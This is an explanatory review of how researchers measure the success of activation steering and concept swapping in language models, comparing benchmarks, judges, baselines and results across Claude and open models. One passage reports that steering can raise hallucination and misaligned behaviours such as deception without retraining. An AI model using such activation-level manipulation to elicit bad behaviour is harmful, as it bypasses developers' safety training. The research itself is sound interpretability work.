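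In one example, Wu and colleagues steered a model with a sparse autoencoder feature for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences while it explained natural selection. The model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants and "attendees". The judge gave the response 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

Wu and colleagues found they needed separate ratings. When they asked the judge for one overall rating, it usually did not lower that rating for a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a method could score well by producing fragments related to the concept and the instruction.

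The same average AxBench score can reflect different success rates. An average of 0.24 could mean that 16% of answers scored 1.5 or that 24% scored 1, with the rest scoring 0 in either case.

### Comparing fixed answers

If a test has two fixed answers, such as "A" and "B", researchers can do without a judge. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) takes the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, before the conversion to probabilities, and subtracts its score for the other answer:

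m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer).

The quantity m equals the log-odds of the wanted answer over the other answer. The effect of steering is Δm, the steered m minus the unsteered m. If the unsteered model gives the wanted answer a probability of 20% and the other 80%, a Δm of 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 2.7 and raises its probability to roughly 40%. The vector has a clear effect, but the model still prefers the other answer.

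The same paper summarises a vector by averaging m over a test set at several steering strengths and fitting a straight line to the averages. It calls the slope "steerability", a measure that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses. Because the measure compares only two tokens, the slope can look good even at strengths where the model can no longer write a sentence.

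Averages can also hide inputs that move the wrong way. If m rises by 3 on 60% of inputs and falls by 2 on the other 40%, the average effect is +1. Braun therefore also reports the share of inputs with a negative Δm. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from each type of training prompt raised m on average, but 29–43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the type. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, the share was about half.

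A swap often has a single target word, such as "Rugby" in place of "Soccer". A strict test requires the target word to become the model's most likely next token, while a lenient test requires only that it be in the top five. In the car example, "immediate" passes the lenient test but at best ties for first place. The fifth most likely word in that example had a probability of only 3%, so a model can pass the lenient test and still hardly ever say the target word. "Rugby" might also be among the top five sports before the intervention.

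### Success against coherence

The term "intervention success rate" comes from *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which set out to test whether interpretability methods describe a model correctly. The rate is how often raising a feature changes the output in the way the feature's label predicts.

The researchers compared sparse autoencoders, linear probes, the logit lens, and the tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction to the logit lens. The baselines were difference-of-means vectors and plain prompting. The lenses only read activations, so to edit activations with them, the researchers raised the chosen token's score and converted the scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix.

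The test used ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. An intervention succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens. The test compared methods by the size of the edit relative to the activation, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, instead of by α.

A steered model can easily pass a test that only checks whether a word appears in its output. One model wrote that its favourite song was "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by Yoga Yoga Yoga, and kept repeating the word. Bhalla and colleagues therefore had another model rate each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and plotted this coherence rating against the success rate. The plot distinguishes a method that reaches 90% success only by making the text incoherent from one that reaches 50% with normal prose.

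When coherence stayed close to normal, steering with the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and with the tuned lens about 60%. The other methods generally did worse, though ReFT-r1, the trained vector from AxBench, was competitive on the one model where Bhalla and colleagues could test it. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. Bhalla and colleagues blame inaccurate labels for the autoencoders' results. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for beans. They think the probes and difference-of-means vectors picked up accidental patterns in the training texts, even though every probe classified its test texts perfectly.

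The lenses had an advantage on this test because it checks for particular words and each lens direction corresponds to a token. No method did well across models on religious references, gendered language or writing in French, and the logit lens could not be used for French at all. The autoencoders had a disadvantage because the researchers replaced each activation with its reconstruction and did not add the reconstruction error back. As a result, on Gemma 2 2B, even an edit that changed no feature moved the activation by 38% of its length.

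### How the choice of strength changes the rate

Suppose researchers try one vector at five strengths, and it succeeds on 0%, 20%, 60%, 20% and 0% of prompts. They could truthfully report three different rates:

- The average over all strengths is 20%.
- The best single strength gives 60%.
- The best strength for each prompt gives between 60% and 100%. With five prompts, one might work only at the second strength, three only at the third and one only at the fourth, which makes 100%. If the prompts that work at the second and fourth strengths also work at the third, choosing per prompt adds nothing.

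The average depends on which strengths the researchers included. Adding two more ineffective strengths at the top of the range would lower it from 20% to 14% without any change to the vector. The success rate at the best single strength is more informative for someone who can tune the vector before using it. The per-prompt rate is realistic only if the user can find the right strength for a new prompt.

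Choosing the best result after seeing the answers also inflates the success rate through chance. If a vector does nothing and any answer has a 10% chance of passing the test, at least one of five independent attempts will pass on 41% of prompts. With 14 attempts, this rises to 77%.

Wu and colleagues guard against this by splitting the data. For each concept, they try 14 strengths on ten instructions, choose the strength with the best score on five of them, and report its score on the other five. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, which contradicts Wu and colleagues' own account. Five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so the choice will sometimes be poor. Jørgensen and Hansen use 20 instructions per feature and repeat the split many times, which makes their estimates steadier.

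The strictest approach is to fix the steering strength in advance. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this in its free-text test of sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, using the same strength to push towards each behaviour and away from it. A low success rate in such a test may only mean that the strength was wrong for some prompts.

### What to compare a rate with

The most basic comparison is with the unsteered model. A request to summarise an academic paper tends to produce a formal tone, so without this comparison a vector for formal tone would get credit for a tone the model would have used anyway. Fan and colleagues drop every combination of prompt and concept that already succeeds without steering (α = 0). Other researchers keep those cases and subtract the unsteered success rate from the steered one. Suppose 30 of 100 answers show the concept without steering and 50 do with it.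 Subtracting gives a gain of 20 percentage points. Dropping the 30 that already succeeded gives a success rate of 29% (20 of the remaining 70), assuming none of those 30 lost the concept under steering.

Any large enough change to a model's internal representations disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone can change a score. Researchers check for this by adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. A random vector lowered the score for such events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The steering vector had a real effect beyond this. At the higher strength, steering towards social events put the score 34 points above the random vector's, and steering away put it 25 points below.

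One random direction could be unrepresentative, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares against five. Even five random directions are fairly easy to outperform, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every direction the model uses. *SteerCheck* (2026) also compares against directions that resemble real activations more closely.

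The third comparison is with prompting. In AxBench, another model writes a prompt telling the steered model to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. Prompting scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for sparse autoencoder features. The prompts also had no strength setting to tune. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is fair for judging ways to control a model, since a prompt is the obvious alternative, but comparing with a random direction is more useful for testing whether a direction represents a concept.

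### How far to trust a model judge

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of steered answers, so most free-text results depend on another model's ratings. Researchers usually test a judge by having people rate a sample of the same answers. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. If two raters agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

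Fan and colleagues report the same value for their dataset of 1.4 million steered answers, where OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano assigned the three labels and three people checked 600 of the answers. Agreement with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, was lower, at 0.74. Both values are high enough to compare methods whose success rates differ widely. Low success rates are less reliable, because a judge that wrongly passes 5% of failed answers would give a 5% success rate to a method that never works.

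Bhalla and colleagues compared their coherence judge with people who rated 100 outputs per model without knowing which method had produced them. The correlations ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 small to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B. A judge could still be too harsh overall, since its ratings would correlate perfectly with people's even if they were always a point lower. Jørgensen and Hansen found signs of such harshness in a small trial, where Danish students gave some more generous ratings than AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini. They found no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular steering methods, but some answers that plainly matched the target concept still got a concept rating of 0, which makes the whole score 0.

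Automatic measures also have problems. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, can be a misleading test of fluency. Bhalla and colleagues found that badly broken, repetitive text could get a good perplexity, because after the same word has appeared twenty times, a twenty-first is very probable.

### Why multiple choice flatters steering

Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change it, and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as choices, the model chose A and agreed to adapt. Without the choices, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

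One reason for the gap is that a multiple-choice test needs only one token to change, while a free-text answer has to show the behaviour and stay coherent for many tokens. Another reason is that researchers often build the vector from multiple-choice questions. In Braun's experiments, the two examples in a training pair differ only in the answer token, such as "A" or "B", so the vector may push the model towards a letter as well as towards the behaviour. Balancing the letters in the training data should cancel this, but according to Braun, the 2024 work on generalization found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens still explained part of the variation.

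*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested whether steering vectors affect the behaviour or just the answer label by reversing which label went with which answer. The steering effect, on a scale standardised against random directions, was 4.94 with the original labels and about zero with the labels reversed. A vector that affected only the behaviour should have worked equally well both times, and one that affected only the label should have produced an equally large effect in the wrong direction after the reversal. The result fits a vector that affects both. In two other answer formats, the effect was about as large as with the original labels, so these vectors did more than favour a letter.

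Log-odds can also improve when steering makes the desired behaviour less likely, as long as the opposite behaviour becomes less likely by a larger margin. Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write continuations that showed a behaviour and continuations that opposed it. They measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each, on a rescaled axis. Among the quarter of continuations with the most room for improvement, the myopia vector lowered the log-likelihood of the patient ones by 0.05, as intended, but also lowered that of the myopic ones by 0.02. The gap between them widened, so the steering would count as a success on a measure based on the difference, although the model had become less likely to write either. Inference-Time Intervention for truthfulness did better, raising truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowering false ones by the same amount.

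Braun and colleagues conclude that the usual measures overestimate how well steering works. They recommend testing it on realistic tasks, including conversations with several turns, and checking separately whether it damages the model's general abilities, which a success rate on the target behaviour does not measure.

Rates measured on free text still depend on the prompts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the same procedure changed sycophancy more on questions about language-processing research than on political ones. Bhalla and colleagues chose prompts that leave room for almost any topic, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", and regard their results as a kind of upper bound. Steering a model to mention yoga while it solves an integral would be a harder test, though success there may not be desirable.

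## How often does steering towards a topic, style or trait work?

In the largest test of steering on free text, Fan and colleagues steered three small open models towards 150 concepts, and only 11–23% of the answers contained the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, have about 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. For every concept, the researchers used the same 50 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They tried difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18, producing 1.4 million answers in total.

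The concepts fall into three groups of 50. The first covers formatting and wording, such as using emojis, writing in uppercase or giving exactly three bullet points. The second covers manner, such as sarcasm, hedging or asking a clarifying question. The third covers personas and topics, such as answering as a lawyer or mentioning physics. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Formatting and wording | Manner | Persona and topic |
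|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

These percentages appear to average over every strength tested, including those that were far too weak or too strong. Fan and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but they present the overall figures as another view of their curves of success against strength. On those curves, success rises with strength, peaks, and then falls as more answers become incoherent. They don't give the success rates at the peaks and say only that success stays low across the whole range.

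Tuning the strength for each concept would probably work better than using the best single strength for all of them, because the strengths that work differ a lot between concepts. For some concepts, the output goes from not showing the concept to being incoherent within a narrow range of strengths, while for others the usable range is wide. The strengths that work also vary with the prompt, but less.

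It is unclear how much tuning the steering strength would help, because methods with the same average success rate across strengths can have very different success rates at their best strength. The averages are also a poor guide to whether difference-of-means vectors or probes are better, because the two methods were tested at different sets of strengths.

Formatting and wording had roughly half the success rate of the other groups. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear steering vectors capture surface features less well than abstract ones, but the choice of concepts may explain part of the gap. The formatting list includes several targets that require counting or timing, such as exactly four sentences or a set closing phrase, and the researchers say they kept some that seemed impossible. Steering adds the same vector at every token, so if the target is three bullet points, the vector doesn't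 change after the third to make the model stop. The manner list includes targets that an answer could easily meet by accident, such as using "however". Fan and colleagues dropped combinations where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, but any disturbance that makes the model write a different answer gives it another chance to include "however". They report no runs with random vectors, which would have shown how often this happens.

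### Personality traits and famous people

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behaviours such as deception, character types such as pirates, famous people such as Marie Curie, and style cues such as double spacing. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage the opposite or something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. From these 200 examples they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 15. To test prompting, they put a plain instruction such as "You are a pirate" before each question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

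| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Famous people | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These are average ratings of the behaviour alone, so a very extraverted answer can score well without making sense. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate coherence separately, and steered answers averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting. The score of 90.8 for personality traits is therefore very different from a 90.8% success rate as Fan and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a coherent answer.

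Steering at a well-chosen strength may reduce coherence less than the average of 49.3 suggests. Bas and Novak averaged over all their trials. These may include the trials from an experiment where they varied the strength from 1 to 20, and coherence fell almost to zero at the top of that range.

Their two experiments also gave different results for which behaviours are easiest to steer. In the comparison with prompting, steering worked best for personality traits. When the researchers varied the steering strength, the effect peaked highest for character types and style cues, while for personality traits it peaked lower and faded sooner. Steering towards famous people worked poorly in both experiments, so that finding is more reliable.

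Bas and Novak argue that steering can change a model's speaking style but can't supply the facts a role requires. They say that adding a Marie Curie vector doesn't bring up her biography unless the prompt already has. Llama clearly has the biography, since prompting scored 89.1, so the problem would be retrieving it. But they tried only one layer and built each vector from ten prompts, and a better vector might retrieve more.

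Results varied widely between behaviours in the same category. Steering raised the hallucination rating more than 60 points above prompting, but steering towards Marie Curie or the role of doctor scored 40 to 60 points below prompting. Bas and Novak regard the first result as a safety risk, because someone with access to a model's activations could bring out bad behaviour without retraining the model. That risk is real, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much more steerable these behaviours are than others. Developers train models not to make things up or seek power, so prompting for those behaviours works less well than prompting a model to talk like a pirate. Pushing a model's activations far from normal may also make it get more facts wrong, whatever the vector represents.

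### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-of-means vectors were far behind prompting, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still. Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that the benchmark had been unfair to autoencoders, mainly because of the features and labels it used.

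AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels for the autoencoder's features. Fan and colleagues decided not to use the list because so many of its concepts, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", were too specific for ordinary prompts. A good answer to a request for a recipe, for example, is unlikely to include such terms.

Jørgensen and Hansen first repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with 100 random features and their existing labels. Their scores were close to those in AxBench, so their way of clamping features and tuning the strength made little difference by itself. They then switched to features they had matched to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. With tags from several of the 11 forums, steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of changing the original weights. Prompting also improved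 with the new labels, presumably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work with than a long automatic description, and still scored higher than steering overall.

On the concept rating alone, the gap between features and prompts nearly closed. Most of the remaining gap in the overall score must therefore come from the other two ratings, for fluency and for following the instruction. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model with an alcohol feature turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The response scored 1.5 out of 2. In another, with a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. This answer got full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

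The Beijing guide also counts against the strong version of Bas and Novak's explanation. It listed the Forbidden City and the Great Wall, neither of which was in the prompt, so steering evidently can bring up facts about a topic. Playing Marie Curie may be harder because the model has to use such facts while still answering the question.

The improvement came from the choice of features as well as from better labels. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with the original automatic labels. This was still true when the researchers left out the step that screens features by their effect on the output. They had tuned the selection method on one layer and seven of the forums, and saw mostly similar results on the other layer and forums.

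Both sides can be right because they tested different things. AxBench shows what to expect from a typical feature with an automatic label. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches between features and tags per forum, so their results show what the better features can do. Someone who already has a concept in mind can't select features this way, and the dictionary may have no good feature for that concept.

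The positive result may also depend on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different public set of autoencoders. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which steered a Llama model with Eiffel Tower features, had more success but found only a narrow range of usable strengths. The best strength was around half the length of a typical activation at the steered layer, and it was hard to find one value that worked across prompts. The model's outputs included the concept more often with clamping than with adding, with no loss of fluency, which contradicts AxBench's findings on Gemma. Steering several features at once was barely better than steering one good one.

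### Single neurons

Steering may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with neurons from the model's MLPs, the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the fixed vector is already part of the model, researchers can steer with it without training anything.

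A neuron's vector can involve every entry of the residual stream, not just one. To find a neuron for a given behaviour, Shone and Dunlap look at the passages that activate it most, an automatic description of it, and the tokens that the J-lens associates with its vector. They choose the neuron using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.

In open-weight models, the chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, though those methods often fail. Neurons are therefore an alternative that takes little compute. The result also suggests that learning a new dictionary, the compute-intensive part of a sparse autoencoder, may add less to steering than choosing the right direction does.

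### Strict rules and agents

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to follow five rules that a program can check: write in lowercase, use one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!" Checking these rules leaves less room for error than judging whether an answer is sarcastic. To build the steering vectors, they ran each model on 1,014 questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then steered the model on other questions without the instruction. An answer passed if it obeyed the rule and a judge model rated it as coherent and addressing the question.

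| Model | No steering | Best steering method | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

Steering had a large effect, but prompting worked more than twice as often on every model. Among the steering methods, difference-of-means vectors, probes and two methods based on principal components did about equally well. A sparse autoencoder feature reached 19.2% on Gemma, and Inference-Time Intervention had almost no effect.

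No steering method got a model to end with "Hope this helps!" Since each rule counts for a fifth of the average, the best method on Qwen must have averaged about 49% success on the other four. Writing in lowercase was easier, while ending with a question was hard, especially for Llama and Gemma. This fits the idea that a constant push works better for rules that apply to every token than for rules that apply at one point. That idea doesn't explain every result, because Bas and Novak found that steering worked for double spacing but was worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

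Cai and colleagues also steered agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Given a request and a list of tools, the agent should call the right tool, ask for missing information, or decline if no tool fits. On Qwen, the best steering method raised the share of correct first decisions from 32.0% to 42.0%, slightly above the 40.5% achieved by prompting. But once the user had supplied the missing information, the agent made a correct tool call in only 16.3% of cases with this method, compared with 24.5% with prompting. On the other two models, prompting did much better than steering even on the first decision.

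In longer conversations, where each tool call affects later ones, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, but few conversations succeeded with any method. Out of 600 conversations, Qwen succeeded in 63 with steering, 57 with prompting and 50 with neither. Llama succeeded in 42, 28 and 18, and Gemma in 7, 6 and 3. Steering beat prompting by only one conversation on Gemma. The comparison also favours steering because it uses the best of several methods, chosen after the results were known. Only the difference on Llama is large enough to take much notice of.

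Steering was a poor way to make the models reason more briefly. On maths problems, prompting shortened their reasoning by 30–42%, while no steering method shortened it by more than about 3% on Qwen or Gemma. A probe vector shortened Llama's reasoning by 23%, but the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34%. Prompting shortened Llama's reasoning by 30%, and 47% of its answers were correct.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

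Average results don't distinguish failed attempts that did nothing from those that made things worse. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* introduced the slope measure of steerability in 2024. According to Bas and Novak, it found many behaviours that no combination of layer and strength could steer, and some for which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. In later tests, Braun also found many inputs for which steering moved the model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

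Those results come from comparing the scores of fixed answers, and the tests on free text have no equivalent comparison. Fan and colleagues would label an answer under-steered whether a vector for formal tone made it more casual or had no effect. Bas and Novak's average ratings combine rises and falls. It is therefore unclear how many free-text failures are reversals, which matters if the aim is to suppress something harmful.

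### The rates side by side

The figures below measure different things, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Test | Models | What the figure measures | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Three models, 1.7–3 billion parameters | Answers that show the concept and are coherent, apparently averaged over all strengths | 11–23% | Not tested |
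| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Average rating of the behaviour from 0 to 100, ignoring coherence | 51–91 | 69–89 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, with tuned strength | 0.24 for difference of means, 0.17 for autoencoder features | 0.89 |
| Cai and colleagues, strict rules | Three models, 8–9 billion parameters | Answers that obey the rule and deal with the question, best method | 28–39% | 90–96% |
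| Cai and colleagues, long agent tasks | The same three models | Conversations completed correctly, best method | 1–11% | 1–10% |

None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, and it is largely unknown how the rates change with size. In Fan and colleagues' test, the largest model had the lowest success rate with difference-of-means vectors, but the three models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. Bas and Novak cite an earlier finding that the effectiveness of a feature-based method doesn't change steadily with size. They also cite a finding that larger models are not necessarily easier to steer, but it comes from research on steering with prompts and may not apply to steering through activations.

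Anthropic's work on Claude shows that steering can have strong effects in commercial models. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a selected example, and the rhyme edit changed a single planned word and worked about half the time. Neither result shows how often steering works across an ordinary list of topics, styles and traits.

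## How often does replacing one thought with another work?

Replacing one concept with another in the middle of a computation can be judged more strictly than making an answer sarcastic or getting it to mention physics, because only one answer may count as a success. Suppose a model is working out how many legs a spider has, and researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in its activations. If the model uses that representation to find the answer, it should now answer 6 instead of 8, and any other number is a failure. When Anthropic tested these edits on Claude models, the exact predicted answer became the model's first choice in 40–70% of trials, depending on the task and the model. The rate was almost 90% for questions about countries and zero for questions about numbers.

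### How a swap works

Call the concept already in the activation the source and its replacement the target, with directions v_s and v_t. A swap first finds the amounts c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the activation h. The two directions can't reproduce all of h, so there is a remainder, r. The swap exchanges the amounts and keeps the remainder:

h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + r  →  h′ = c_t v_s + c_s v_t + r.

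*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the same edit in matrix form, with a strength α:

c = V†h,  h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c).

The matrix V has the two directions as its columns. Its pseudoinverse, V†, finds the best-fitting amount of each direction, and σ exchanges the two entries of c. An ordinary swap has α = 1.

Take the earlier directions for "cat" and "dog", (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation (3.6, 0.8, 2). Only dog contributes to the second entry, so 0.8 there means one unit of dog. That unit also adds 0.6 to the first entry, which leaves three units of cat. The remainder is (0, 0, 2). Exchanging the amounts gives

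1 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.8, 2.4, 2).

At double strength, the edit moves the activation twice as far, to (2, 4, 2), which contains five units of dog and minus one unit of cat. This is no longer an exchange, because the edit adds more dog than there originally was cat and leaves a negative amount of cat.

Multiplying out the formula shows that a swap adds α(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s) to the activation. The swap therefore steers along the difference between the two directions, with the activation determining the strength. If the source is barely present, the change is small, which is one reason weakly present concepts are hard to swap. In the main experiments, the researchers apply the swap at every token position across a band of middle layers.

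### Naming a different item

The soccer and rugby example comes from a test that covered 14 categories. In each trial, the researchers replaced the item the model was about to name with another from the same category, chosen at random from those outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

All the targets started outside the top ten, so none would have passed this test without the swap. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the swaps on three open models and also measured how often the target reached first place. On Qwen3.6-27B, the largest of the three, the target reached the top five in 69% of trials and first place in 49%. Claude's rate for first place may also be well below 88%.

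J-lens directions should do best on the naming test, because they are built to make the model say particular words. More surprisingly, they can also redirect a computation when the model never writes the corresponding word.

### Changing an unspoken step

The spider prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens finds it in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

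*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has other examples with different kinds of steps. Given a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small", the model answers "big" in Chinese. Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". In another example, the prompt contains a record of choices between A and B that ends in A, followed by a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model chose A again after a happy outcome and switched to B after a sad one. Exchanging the directions for repeating and switching reversed the choice in both cases.

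The researchers wrote 50 two-step factual questions, each with a known unspoken step. They swapped that step for a random alternative of the same kind, and counted a success only if the answer that fits the alternative came first. The swap succeeded on 54% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could partly be chance. In a related experiment with 90 two-step prompts, 60% of the swaps succeeded.

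About three in ten swaps failed on the larger models, even though the conditions favoured the method. The unspoken steps all had single-token names, the researchers had first confirmed that the J-lens could find them, and the unmodified model answered nearly all of the questions correctly.

The researchers applied swaps at different ranges of layers, and replacing the unspoken step ("spider" with "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than replacing the answer ("8" with "6"). This is good evidence that later layers used the new animal to work out a new answer. If the "ant" direction already contained some "6", and the swap simply inserted that answer, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

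Success also depends on how the swapped directions are found. On all three Claude models, swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions changed the answer less often than J-lens swaps. J-lens swaps worked much less often when the concept's name had several tokens. The template lens, which builds a direction from passages that stop just before a word, did about as well on multi-token names as on single-token ones across 112 swaps, about half of them with multi-token names. For a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template-lens direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens has only the fragments "tch" and "beeth" for these names, and swapping those did not work.

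### One swap for many questions

If an activation represents France in a form the whole model can use, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. In one example, the researchers replaced the activation for France with the one for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

They then ran the same test with four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. Each kind had four concepts and four questions. Each of the 16 questions allowed 12 swaps between different concepts, for 192 trials in total. The predicted answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. At double strength, it came first in 101, or 53%.

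Success varied widely with the type of concept. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. The other 34 successes, mostly with months, came from the 96 trials with months and animals. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the predicted answer often ranked lower in its list of likely answers. Many of the ordinary swaps seem to have moved the model in the right direction but not far enough, which fits with the improvement at double strength.

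The 40% figure depends heavily on the mix of concepts. Testing only countries would have given 88%, and testing more numbers would have given less than 40%. The 192 trials also reuse 16 concepts, so they are weaker evidence about concepts in general than trials on 192 different concepts would be.

### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

Whether a swap works also depends on what the model is doing with the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test with eight passages, each in a language that the prompt didn't name. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Swaps changed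 the answers to such questions in nearly every trial.

But when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about as often during these tasks as during the others, so the swap had something to replace. The model evidently used a different representation of the language for these tasks, one that the swap didn't change.

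A similar test used the number of characters in each line of a passage. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties. The model then answered 65 instead of 46 when asked for the length of a line, and S instead of F when asked for the first letter of that number. But when it had to continue the passage, it still broke the line in the same place. The results were similar across 11 passages. Swaps can therefore work on numbers, although they never worked on the number words in the 16-function test.

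These tests make a failed swap harder to interpret. A researcher who swapped "Spanish" for "French" to change a model's language, and checked only the text it then wrote, would conclude that the direction has no effect.

### The same swaps on open models

Wang and Reid tested whether the J-lens works on looped models, which send an activation through the same layers several times. They used Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which repeated a block of four layers 16 times in these tests. They compared these with Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 ordinary layers. The Qwen test is also the closest thing to a direct replication of the Claude results.

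| Test | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, target in the top five | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-step questions, new answer first | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| 16 functions, new answer first | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| 16 functions at double strength | 53% | Not reported | 7% | 1% |

Qwen's results are close to Claude's on the 16 functions and close to Haiku's on the two-step questions. Anthropic developed the J-lens and tested it on its own models, but the method evidently also works on a model from another company, and outside researchers can check the result.

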